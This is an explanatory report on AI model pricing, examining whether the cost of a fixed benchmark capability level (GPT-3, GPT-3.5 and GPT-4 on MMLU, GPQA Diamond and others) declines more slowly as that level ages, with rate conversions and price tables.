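# Whether the price of a fixed level of AI capability falls more slowly as that level ages

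## What does it mean for a fixed level of AI capability to get cheaper?

Large language models are programs that take in text and generate text in reply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies sell access to their models through application programming interfaces (APIs). A customer's software sends requests to the company's computers, and the customer pays by the amount of text the model handles. Since November 2021, when OpenAI opened its model GPT-3 to the public, the price of a given standard of performance has fallen by roughly a factor of ten a year. It is less clear whether the price keeps falling that fast as the standard ages, or whether the decline slows, perhaps to the rate at which computer chips improve.

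### Tokens, prices and costs

Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Input tokens are the text the customer sends, and output tokens, which usually cost more, are the text the model generates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page of one of the strongest current models, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Analysts commonly combine the two prices in an average that counts input three times and output once, which for Fable 5.2 gives (3 × $8 + $40) / 4 = $16 per million tokens. "Token price" below means this weighted average unless otherwise noted.

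The token price leaves out how many tokens a model needs. This matters most for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer. Customers pay the output rate for this text even though it doesn't appear in the answer. The cost per task is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses, so it can move differently from the token price. In February 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gave an example from FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of the answers right. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost of this performance fell about threefold even though the price per token roughly tripled, because the number of tokens fell almost ninefold.

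### How to build a price series for a fixed level

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GPQA Diamond tests science at the PhD level. A capability level is a fixed minimum score on a particular benchmark. "GPT-3.5 level" on MMLU means a score of at least 64.8%, which is what GPT-3.5 scored. Such names are shorthand, because a later model can match GPT-4 on one benchmark and fall short on another. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU and 33% on GPQA Diamond, and a model may reach only one of those scores.

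The age of a level is the time since any commercially available model first reached the score. The price of a level on a given date is the lowest price of any model that reaches the score. To trace that price over time, Epoch AI went through models in order of release and kept only those that reached the score and cost less than every earlier model that had reached it. It counted a price cut to an existing model as a new entry with its own date. The table shows the result for a score of 56% on GPQA Diamond, using prices and scores from Epoch AI's data.

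| Date | Model | Score | Token price | Enters the series? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | $6.00 | Yes, first to reach the level |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | $3.50 | No, score too low |
| September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61% | $2.19 | Yes |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | No, score too low |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | $0.48 | Yes |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62% | $0.18 | Yes |

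The price of this level fell by a factor of 33 in under eight months. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price against the date and took the yearly rate from the slope. It required at least four entries, and this series has exactly four. Across six benchmarks and many levels, the rates ranged from 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. Some of the largest rates are extrapolated from less than a year of data. A 33-fold fall in seven and a half months, for example, corresponds to about 260x a year only if it continues at the same pace. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of this analysis because their token prices understate what they cost to use.

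The price of a fixed level of capability can fall while the price of the best model on sale rises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two of the leading models of mid-2024, had token prices of $6.00 and $7.50, compared with $16 for Fable 5.2 now. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both trends using the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. A given score became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while running the most capable models became 3 to 18 times more expensive, because those models were larger and generated more reasoning. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) describes these trends as scaling and efficiency. Developers reach new capability by spending more on each answer, and that capability then gets cheaper.

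A third approach, following the price of one particular model, shows a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared the approaches using 21,024 posted prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year, compared with about 40% a year when Zhu held capability constant. Providers seldom change the prices of old models much, and most of the improvement reaches customers through new models that offer more for a similar price. The 40% figure is not directly comparable with a tenfold fall because it describes the whole range of models on sale, while the price of a capability level is the price of the cheapest model that reaches it.

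### Converting between rates

Writers state the speed of the price decline in different units. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report an average fall of 47% a quarter. At that rate, 53% of the price remains after one quarter and 0.53⁴, or about 7.9%, remains after four. The annual factor, which is how many times cheaper the level becomes in a year, is therefore (1/0.53)⁴ ≈ 12.7, which they round to 13x.

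The log rate is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a price falls in a period. Here the price falls by a factor of 12.7 a year, so the log rate is ln(12.7) ≈ 2.54 a year, or 0.635 a quarter. Dividing ln(2) ≈ 0.693 by the yearly log rate gives the halving time, 0.27 years or about 3.3 months.

| Fall in a quarter | Annual factor | Log rate per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.6x | 0.46 | 18 months |
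| 33% | 5x | 1.61 | 5.2 months |
| 44% | 10x | 2.30 | 3.6 months |
| 47% | 13x | 2.54 | 3.3 months |
| 62% | 50x | 3.91 | 2.1 months |
| 82% | 900x | 6.80 | 1.2 months |

Log rates are useful for separating causes because the logs of factors that multiply can be added. Suppose in one year better chips halve the cost of a computation, and a smaller model reaches the same score with a fifth of the computation. The price falls by a factor of 2 × 5 = 10. In natural logs this is 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30, so the chips account for 30% of the fall.

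A slowdown here means a decline in the log rate at which the price falls. A price that falls tenfold every year goes from $10 to $1 and then to 10 cents. The customer saves $9 in the first year and only 90 cents in the second, but the rate is constant, so the price follows a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic price axis. A slowdown would bend that line towards the horizontal.

### Early statements of the trend

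*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), a November 2024 article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, tracked the price of the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU. In November 2021 only GPT-3 qualified, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later the cheapest was Llama 3.2 3B, at $0.06. It is a small open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and competing companies can sell access to it. The price had fallen by a factor of 1,000, or 10x a year on average. For a higher level, an MMLU score of 83, Appenzeller found a 62-fold fall since March 2023, or about 12x a year.

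Averages like these don't show how the rate of decline changed from year to year. A thousandfold fall over three years could be 10x in each year, but it could also be 100x, then 5x, then 2x. Appenzeller attributed the fall in price to several independent causes and doubted that all of them would continue. One was quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits so that chips can process them more cheaply. Providers had begun at 16 bits and expected to reach 4, so it was unclear how much further they could go. He warned that the decline might slow across the whole market at some later date, but he did not compare old levels with new ones.

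Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As evidence, he cited a 150-fold fall in the token price between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He compared this rate with Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, which he put at a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6x a year.

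The example does not fit the rule well. A factor of 150 in about sixteen months is more than 40x a year, well above ten. It also does not match the prices that Epoch AI collected, in which the token price fell by a factor of five, from $37.50 for GPT-4 to $7.50 for GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024 at $0.26, gives a factor of about 150. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond but not on MMLU, so whether it offered the same level of capability depends on the benchmark. Altman's tenfold rule is best read as a round number for the average yearly fall, close to what Appenzeller had found.

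Epoch AI, however, considered it unclear whether the steepest price falls in its data, which had occurred within the previous year, would continue. Cottier repeated the doubt in May 2025 but was fairly confident that a capability becomes much cheaper soon after it first appears. By September 2026 Roodman and Bye were reporting that the price decline for a given level tends to slow over time.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

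The idea that prices fall quickly at first and then settle at the pace of hardware improvement combines separate claims about whether the price decline slows, why it slows, and what rate it settles at. The last two only arise if the decline slows. Even then, it could slow for a different reason than the one proposed, or settle at a different rate.

The claim about the rate is that a level's price falls at a lower log rate as the level ages. Altman's rule implies instead that a three-year-old level still gets ten times cheaper each year. The claim would be false if old levels kept their early log rates. It would be weaker if levels of every age slowed down together, since something about the period would then be a better explanation than age. A few months with little price change are not enough to establish either pattern, because prices fall in steps when new models arrive. In Zhu's index,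 for example, February and September 2025 accounted for half of the total change over a year and a half.

The proposed cause of the slowdown is that developers run out of ways to reach the same score with a smaller model. Model shrinkage here means reaching a score with fewer active parameters, the numbers inside the model that are used to process each token, so that each token needs less computation. One method is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Under this proposal, models below some size can't reach the score at all. The explanation would be wrong if the cheapest models that reach the score kept shrinking at the old pace while the price decline slowed.

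A rival explanation is that the markup, the ratio of the price to the provider's own cost of serving the model, shrinks as a level ages. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level before competition removes it. Gundlach and colleagues argue that companies cannot charge much more for open-weight models than the chips cost to run, because any competitor can offer the same model. If price declines slowed with age for proprietary models but not for open-weight ones, shrinking markups would therefore be the more likely cause.

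The claim about the end point is that an old level eventually gets cheaper only as fast as hardware price-performance improves, meaning the computation or memory bandwidth that a dollar of chip time buys. It could count against this claim if the prices of old levels kept falling much faster than the hardware rate for years, or if they stopped falling while chips continued to improve. A slowdown alone would not confirm the claim, because prices could still be falling much faster than hardware improves. If hardware improved by 1.6x a year, the rate Altman gives for Moore's law, and the price of an old level still fell by 5x a year, hardware would explain less than a third of the decline on a log scale.

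## How did the price of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 level performance fall over time?

The longest price records for fixed capability levels use MMLU, because GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all have scores on it. Epoch AI's data from March 2025 contain a price series for each of these levels, the oldest starting in November 2021. The pattern differs by level. The price of GPT-3 level performance fell slowly, then very quickly, then slowly again. The price of GPT-3.5 level performance fell fastest in its first year, while that of GPT-4 level performance fell much faster in its second year than in its first. Since October 2024, the lowest known prices for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 level performance have fallen by less than a factor of two a year.

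### The three series

Epoch AI took most of its prices from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. It used its own records for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, whose prices Artificial Analysis did not publish. Those records supplied only 9 of the study's 36 distinct price observations, but these include the first six of the nine entries for GPT-3 level.

When a developer sold access to its own model, Epoch AI used the developer's price. For open-weight models that their developers didn't sell access to, including Meta's Llama models, it used the median price across the companies hosting them. If the price depended on prompt length, it used the price for the shortest prompts. Most benchmark scores came from Artificial Analysis, and Epoch AI filled gaps with scores from Papers with Code or the developers. It may have missed some cheap models, but thought this unlikely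 to change the trends much because the cheapest models at a given level tend to be well known.

The table lists every date when a new model or a price cut lowered the price of at least one of the three levels.

| Date | Model | GPT-3 level (43.9%) | GPT-3.5 level (64.8%) | GPT-4 level (86%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Nov 2021 | GPT-3 | $60.00 | | |
| 1 Sep 2022 | GPT-3, price cut | $20.00 | | |
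| 30 Nov 2022 | GPT-3.5 | | $20.00 | |
| 6 Mar 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 | $2.00 | |
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | | | $37.50 |
| 18 Jul 2023 | Llama 2 13B | $0.56 | | |
| 6 Nov 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new version | | $0.75 | |
| 6 Nov 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | | | $15.00 |
| 1 Dec 2023 | Llama 2 7B | $0.20 | | |
| 4 Mar 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | | $0.50 | |
| 14 Apr 2024 | Llama 2 7B, price cut | $0.13 | | |
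| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | | $0.13 | |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | | | $7.50 |
| 23 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | | | $2.19 |
| 23 Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 | $0.10 | |
| 24 Sep 2024 | Llama 3.2 3B | $0.08 | | |
| 3 Oct 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 | $0.07 | |
| 5 Feb 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | | | $0.18 |

The GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series both end with Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, whose score of 75% meets both thresholds. Only OpenAI's prices appear in the first 20 months of the GPT-3 series, the first 15 months of the GPT-3.5 series and the first 14 months of the GPT-4 series, so the early price changes reflect one company's pricing decisions.

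### Rates by segment

The annual factor for a price fall between two dates is the first price divided by the second, raised to the power of 365 over the number of days between them. The price of GPT-3 level performance, for example, fell from $20 to $0.20 in 456 days, which gives 100^(365/456) ≈ 40x a year.

| Level | Period | Price | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Nov 2021 to Sep 2022 | $60 to $20 | 4.1x |
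| GPT-3 | Sep 2022 to Dec 2023 | $20 to $0.20 | 40x |
| GPT-3 | Dec 2023 to Oct 2024 | $0.20 to $0.07 | 3.5x |
| GPT-3 | Whole series | $60 to $0.07 | 10.5x |
| GPT-3.5 | Nov 2022 to Nov 2023 | $20 to $0.75 | 34x |
| GPT-3.5 | Nov 2023 to Oct 2024 | $0.75 to $0.07 | 14x |
| GPT-3.5 | Whole series | $20 to $0.07 | 21.5x |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 to Nov 2023 | $37.50 to $15 | 4.1x |
| GPT-4 | Nov 2023 to Feb 2025 | $15 to $0.18 | 34x |
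| GPT-4 | Whole series | $37.50 to $0.18 | 17x |

The overall rate at which the price of GPT-3 level performance fell agrees with the 10x a year in Appenzeller's article for Andreessen Horowitz. He took historical prices from the Internet Archive, used a simple average of input and output prices, and left out Google's models, so the result doesn't depend on Epoch AI's particular choices.

The price of GPT-3.5 level performance came closest to falling quickly at first and then more slowly. But the price of GPT-4 level performance fell more than eight times as fast after November 2023 as before. Epoch AI also found faster price declines after January 2024 at many other performance levels.

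The fall in the price of GPT-4 level performance looks less unusual when compared with that of GPT-3 level performance at the same age. Both prices fell about 4x a year for the first eight or nine months, then 34x to 40x a year for the next fifteen months. The decline for GPT-3 level slowed again at two years. The GPT-4 level data end a little before that age, so they don't show whether its decline would have slowed at the same point. GPT-3.5 level had no slow start, because OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at a tenth of the price after three months.

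The fitted prices that Epoch AI published imply a decline of about 12x a year for GPT-3 level and about 16x a year for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 level. These average rates don't show that the decline slowed for GPT-3.5 level and accelerated for GPT-4 level. When GPT-4o set the price of GPT-4 level in May 2024, it was $7.50, well above the fitted $2.63. By February 2025 the actual price was $0.18, half the fitted price.

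### How much depends on where the segments begin and end

Each series has five to nine entries, and some of the price drops between them are very large. Moving the dividing date by one entry can therefore shift most of a price fall from one period to the other. The next table splits each series in two, at different dates. A price drop on the dividing date counts towards the earlier period.

| Level | Date of the cut | Annual factor before | Annual factor after |
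|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | September 2022 | 4.1x | 15x |
| GPT-3 | March 2023 | 14x | 8x |
| GPT-3 | July 2023 | 17x | 5.6x |
| GPT-3 | December 2023 | 17x | 3.5x |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | 6,300x | 8x |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2023 | 34x | 14x |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2024 | 19x | 29x |
| GPT-3.5 | May 2024 | 33x | 4.7x |
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 4.1x | 34x |
| GPT-4 | 13 May 2024 | 4x | 160x |
| GPT-4 | 23 May 2024 | 11x | 34x |

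Within these dates, the evidence that the price decline slowed for GPT-3.5 level performance is weak, because the result depends on where the period is split. If it is split in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku, the decline speeds up from 19x to 29x a year. If it is split two months later, when Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash at about a quarter of Haiku's price, the decline slows sharply. The 6,300x annual figure is an extreme case, extrapolated from a tenfold fall in 96 days.

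The late slowdown at GPT-3 level is more robust. The price fell 3.5x to 5.6x a year up to October 2024, whether the measurement starts in July 2023, December 2023 or April 2024. The exact timing of the slowdown is less certain. Epoch AI's first price for Llama 2 7B dates from December 2023, but Meta had released that model in July, together with the 13B version already in the series. An earlier date would sharpen the contrast: if a host was charging $0.20 for the 7B model from July, the price fell about 190x a year in the fast phase and only 2.4x a year after it.

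For GPT-4 level performance, every cut in the table shows the price decline accelerating, but that result depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Before Google released it on 5 February 2025, the price had stood at $2.19 for more than eight months. As of the day before the release, the price had fallen 4.7x a year since November 2023, close to the 4.1x a year of the first eight months. The data up to that day would have suggested that GPT-4 level performance was getting cheaper at a steady and rather modest pace.

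### The 280-fold fall

The best-known figure from these series is for GPT-3.5-level performance. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), reports that the price fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. HAI worked with Epoch AI on the analysis. The final price is rounded. The programmer Simon Willison listed Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B at 3.75 cents per million input tokens and 15 cents per million output tokens. Weighted three to one toward input, these average 6.56 cents, which makes the fall about 305-fold.

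The fall took about 22 months (673 days), from 30 November 2022 to 3 October 2024. The survey incorrectly gives the period as about one and a half years, and the institute's online summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025), as about 18 months. Press coverage, including Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280-fold, but harmful incidents rise 56% in last year*, repeated the shorter figure.

A 286-fold fall is 21.5x a year over the actual dates, but 43x a year over 18 months. Close to 18 months did pass between GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023 and the end of the series, but the price was already down to $2 at the start of that period. It fell 29-fold from there, or about 8x a year.

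A second example in the survey has a similar problem. It gives the price of a model scoring above 50% on GPQA as $15 in May 2024 and $0.12 in December 2024. In Epoch AI's data, $15 was the price of GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and GPT-4o had halved that price by mid-May 2024. The 125-fold fall therefore took thirteen months rather than the seven implied by the survey's dates.

### Prices in 2026

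Extending the series requires models with both a current price and an MMLU score, but few new models have both because developers and evaluators have moved to harder tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten answer options per question. Accuracy is typically 16% to 33% lower on MMLU-Pro, so its scores can't replace MMLU scores.

The cheapest offers with known scores come from DeepInfra, a company that hosts open-weight models. Future AGI's *DeepInfra models & pricing* lists Llama 3.2 3B at $0.02 for both input and output, Mistral NeMo at $0.019 for input and $0.03 for output, and a fast version of Llama 3.1 8B at $0.02 for input and $0.04 for output. The listing is undated, but LLM Reference's *Mistral NeMo Instruct (2407)*, refreshed on 26 October 2026, gives a consistent price for Mistral NeMo and ranks DeepInfra as the cheapest of nine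 providers.

Llama 3.2 3B scored 64.0% on MMLU in Epoch AI's data, which is enough for GPT-3 level and just short of GPT-3.5 level. Mistral NeMo reached 64.8% but not 68%. Rewording the prompts can shift MMLU results by 4% to 5%, according to Stanford HAI, so the order of these two models is uncertain. Their prices are so close that the order makes little difference here.

The best candidate for GPT-4 level is Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Wyse's *DeepInfra pricing, features, company info, and alternatives* lists it at $0.071 for input and $0.10 for output on 25 April 2026. The model has no MMLU score comparable with Epoch AI's, but it very probably would score above 86%, because it later led the open-weight models on Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. Llama 3.1 405B, an earlier leader there, had scored 87% on MMLU.

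| Level | End of Epoch AI's series | Cheapest candidate in 2026 | Token price | Annual factor since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $0.066, October 2024 | Llama 3.2 3B | $0.020 | 1.8x |
| GPT-3.5 | $0.066, October 2024 | Mistral NeMo | $0.022 | 1.7x |
| GPT-4 | $0.18, February 2025 | Qwen3-235B, score unknown | $0.078 | 2.0x |

The factors for the two older levels assume that the listed prices applied in late October 2026. An earlier, dated price gives nearly the same factor. xpay's *DeepInfra* recorded Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 71% on MMLU, at $0.02 and $0.05 on 3 May 2026, or $0.0275 on average. That is a decline of 1.7x a year from October 2024.

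These figures may overstate the decline, because Epoch AI used the median price across hosts for most open-weight models, whereas the 2026 prices are those of the cheapest host. Prices can differ widely between hosts. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b averages $0.074 on DeepInfra, according to CloudPrice, and $0.25 in DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing*, more than three times as much. Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral NeMo and Llama 3.1 8B were all on sale by October 2024, so newer models don't explain the apparent fall since then. Zhu found that prices for existing models fell by only about 7% a year across the market, which is a reason to suspect that the switch to cheapest-host prices contributed to the fall.

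However, a comparison that avoids the median gives a similar rate. The cheapest model Appenzeller listed in November 2024 was Llama 3.2 3B, at $0.06 from a third-party host. The same model now costs a third of that, so its price has fallen by about 1.8x a year.

Missing scores create an error in the other direction, since a newer, cheaper model may reach a level without a published MMLU score. In June 2026, LLM Suite's *GPT-5 Nano* listed Ling-2.6-flash as the cheapest of 298 models. Running the site's sample workload of 300 million input and 100 million output tokens on it cost $6, or $0.015 per million tokens. If Ling-2.6-flash reaches GPT-3.5 level, the price decline at that level since October 2024 rises from 1.7x to about 2.4x a year. If it reaches GPT-4 level, the decline at that level since February 2025 rises from 2x to about 6x a year.

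Price declines at the two older levels slowed considerably on any of these assumptions. Even 2.4x a year is far below the 14x that GPT-3.5 level averaged in the year before October 2024, and below the 3.5x of GPT-3 level. The evidence for GPT-4 level is much less firm, because whether its price fell slowly or fairly fast depends on a single model whose score is unknown.

### The bottom of the price range

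The largest American developers have stopped making their smallest models cheaper. The table gives token prices for successive models at or near the bottom of each company's range.

| Company | Models in order of release |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B $0.066; Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite $0.175; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite $0.56; Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite $0.85 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini $0.26; GPT-5 nano $0.14; GPT-5.4 nano $0.46 |
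| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku $0.50; Claude 3.5 Haiku $1.60 |

Google currently charges $0.30 for input and $2.50 for output with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, an average price about 13 times that of Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B two years earlier. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) lists the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as still the company's cheapest model in October 2026, which implies that Google no longer sells Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, the last model in the two older series. A customer who buys only from Google now pays 2.7 times as much for its cheapest model as in October 2024, though the model is more capable.

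OpenAI lowered its entry price and then raised it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 nano* lists $0.05 for input and $0.40 for output, about half the average price of GPT-4o mini. But GPT-5 nano is a reasoning model, so it can use many more tokens for the same question. Its successor costs $0.20 and $1.25 in OpenAI's *API Pricing*, more than three times as much on average. OpenAI still sells GPT-5 nano but has deprecated the dated version from August 2025. It recommends the newer GPT-5.6 Luna for most new work of this kind.

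Amazon slightly undercut Google's cheapest model in December 2024 with Nova Micro, which cost $0.035 for input and $0.14 for output, or $0.061 on average. *Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices*, a news report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Nova Micro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B on all 12 tests that Amazon reported. ModelCompare's *Nova Micro* still lists the original price in 2026.

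Newer models on DeepInfra also tend to cost more than the old ones that set the lowest prices. Google's small open-weight model Gemma 4 E4B averages $0.04 there, twice as much as Llama 3.2 3B. DeepInfra sells a recent version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at $0.147 after a 51% discount, nearly twice the April price of Qwen3-235B. Ling-2.6-flash is the exception, so new models can still lower the minimum price.

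A higher entry price does not make an old level more expensive as long as someone still sells an older model that reaches it. Open-weight models make this possible, because a host can keep offering Llama 3.2 3B whatever Meta releases next. But a new small model at $0.46 or $0.85 can't lower the price of a level that already costs two cents, however capable the model is. The price of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 level performance will therefore fall further only if hosts cut the price of old open-weight models or developers release new ones that cost even less to run.

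## How does the rate of decline change with age across many benchmarks?

The three MMLU levels have different price histories, and a single cheap model can change the shape of each one. A study of many levels on several benchmarks depends less on any one release. Roodman (2026) did such a study for Epoch AI, *The plunging price of thought*, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It is the most direct test so far of whether the decline slows as a level ages, and it found a large slowdown. Prices were falling by a factor of about 75 a year for newly reached levels and about 4.7 a year for levels that were two years old.

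### What the study measured

Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at different points in time. He measured the cost per question, including reasoning tokens, rather than the price per token. Roodman and Bye write in their summary that the data cover about three years. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026), the main series follows models that score at least 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, and the other benchmarks include FrontierMath and chess puzzles.

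Across all five benchmarks, the cost of a given score fell an average of 47% a quarter, or 13x a year. Roodman and Bye write that coarser evidence extends this rate back to November 2021, but TechSpot notes that the pre-2023 figures are estimates based partly on extrapolated trends. The MMLU series offer some independent support, since the price of GPT-3-level performance fell 10.5x a year between 2021 and 2024.

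The average of 13x a year is much lower than the median of 50x a year in Epoch AI's March 2025 analysis, which included some series with less than a year of data. If prices fall fastest when a capability level is new, short series will tend to give higher rates, so the slowdown may explain part of the gap.

The 13x average is also above the 5x to 10x a year that Gundlach and colleagues found. They ran one set of regressions on all their models together and another on groups of models with similar performance. Their data ended before the sharp cost reductions of mid-2026.

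### The rate at each age

The table converts the published quarterly rates into the other units.

| Age of level | Fall in a quarter | Annual factor | Log rate per quarter | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 66% | 75x | 1.08 | 1.9 months |
| Average over all ages | 47% | 13x | 0.63 | 3.3 months |
| Two years | 32% | 4.7x | 0.39 | 5.4 months |

The quarterly decline in cost slows from 66% to 32% after two years, which Roodman and Bye describe as falling half as fast. That is true of the percentages but understates the slowdown in the log rate, which drops from 1.08 to 0.39 a quarter, or to 36% of its starting value. Percentages compress differences between fast declines because a price can't fall by more than 100%. One quarter at the faster rate leaves 34% of the cost, while two quarters at the slower rate leave 0.68² ≈ 46%. It takes 2.8 quarters at the slower rate to match one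 at the faster rate.

The summary uses log rates to compare AI with other technologies, and it reports that AI costs fell 18 times as fast as lithium battery costs. TechSpot reports that battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, a log rate of ln(100)/33 ≈ 0.14 a year. The AI average of 13x a year is a log rate of 2.54, and 2.54/0.14 ≈ 18. Measured by log rate, a two-year-old level gets cheaper about a third as fast as a new one, not half as fast.

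The 75x figure is the speed of decline at the start, so a level whose decline then slows will become less than 75 times cheaper in its first year. How much cheaper depends on how the rate changes between the two published ages. If r(a) is the log rate at age a, the price falls by a factor of exp(∫₀ᴬ r(a) da) by age A. The next table gives this factor for two simple paths from 1.08 to 0.39 a quarter. The log rate drops by the same amount every quarter in one path and by the same proportion, about 12%, in the other.

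| Period | Log rate drops by equal amounts | Log rate shrinks by equal proportions |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 37x | 29x |
| Second year | 9.4x | 7.5x |
| Both years | 350x | 220x |

On either path, the factor by which a new level's price falls is about four times as large in the first year as in the second. The rate of decline slows to the average of 13x a year when the level is 12 to 15 months old. Roodman and Bye illustrate that average with a car whose price drops from $50,000 to $296 in two years, a 169-fold decline (13 × 13). At the age-specific rates for a level that has just appeared, the car's price would instead drop to between about $140 and $230. At the rate for a level that is already two years old, it would drop only to about $2,300 over the next two years, even if the decline slowed no further.

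### Comparison with the MMLU series

These rates agree with the older price series for mature levels but not for young ones. The price of GPT-3 level performance fell 3.5x a year between the ages of two and three, slightly slower than the 4.7x for two-year-old levels. But in their first eight or nine months, the prices of GPT-3 and GPT-4 level performance fell only about 4x a year, while the new study implies several times that rate for a typical level of that age. This may be because OpenAI was the only seller in both MMLU series during those months, whereas a typical level in the newer data may have faced competition much sooner.

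The MMLU series also cover ages that the newer data don't. If the log rate kept shrinking by 12% a quarter after the second year, the price of GPT-3 level performance would have fallen about 1.8x a year between October 2024 and October 2026, which is the rate implied by DeepInfra's prices. The same curve gives 2.8x a year for GPT-3.5 level, compared with a recorded 1.7x. The agreement is only suggestive, because the curve rests on two published numbers and the comparison is between cost per question on one set of benchmarks and token prices on another. The path in which the log rate falls by an equal amount each quarter can't continue for long, because the decline would stop completely shortly after the third year.

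### From o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna

The study's best-known example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 questions. Roodman and Bye estimate that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could reach that score in January 2025 for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004 a question. The cost of the whole test therefore fell from about $59 to 8 cents. These rounded prices give a 750-fold fall, while the study's figure is 725-fold.

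A 725-fold fall in 18 months is 725^(12/18) ≈ 81x a year, and the actual period was slightly shorter, so the annual rate was slightly higher. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) offers this case as an example of the 13-fold average, but it is far from typical. At 13x a year, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

The example also shows no sign of the slowdown. A 725-fold fall over six quarters averages 67% a quarter, almost exactly the study's rate for brand-new levels. If the rate had declined with age along either of the two paths above, the cost would have fallen 90- to 140-fold. The example has only a start and an end, so we can't tell whether the cost fell faster early or late. But it shows that the cost of an individual level can fall at the steep initial rate, on average, for a year and a half.

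The starting date in the summary, 31 January 2025, may be wrong. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model in the same family, on that day and the full o3 in April. If the $0.30 price is for the full model, the fall took only about 15 months and the annual factor was above 150x.

### Mathematics, games and FrontierMath

The average rate differs between subjects, though less than it differs between ages.

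| Subject | Fall in a quarter | Annual factor | Log rate per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 39% to 43% | 7x to 10x | 0.49 to 0.56 |
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13x | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 50% to 52% | 16x to 19x | 0.69 to 0.73 |

A difference in subject matter is unlikely to explain the age pattern by itself. The log rate of decline for mathematics is 1.2 to 1.5 times the rate for games, while the rate for new levels is 2.8 times the rate for two-year-old ones. Even if every new level came from mathematics and every old level from games, the gap between the subjects' averages would be too small to produce the age pattern. This is only a rough check, because the averages mix levels of different ages.

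Costs also fall unevenly, which the averages don't show. TechSpot reports that costs fell steadily on some benchmarks, while on others they changed little for long periods and then dropped suddenly. FrontierMath is the clearest example of a sudden drop. The cost of reaching a given score on it changed little between 2025 and 2026, then fell sharply in mid-2026.

Models with the same FrontierMath score can differ greatly in cost. Epoch AI requires a model to submit a short Python program that returns the answer, but lets it reason and run code first, so models can use very different amounts of text. In the earlier comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the cost of scoring about 27% fell roughly threefold between April and December 2025, or about 5x a year. This is slow for a new AI capability level, though it would be rapid for most products.

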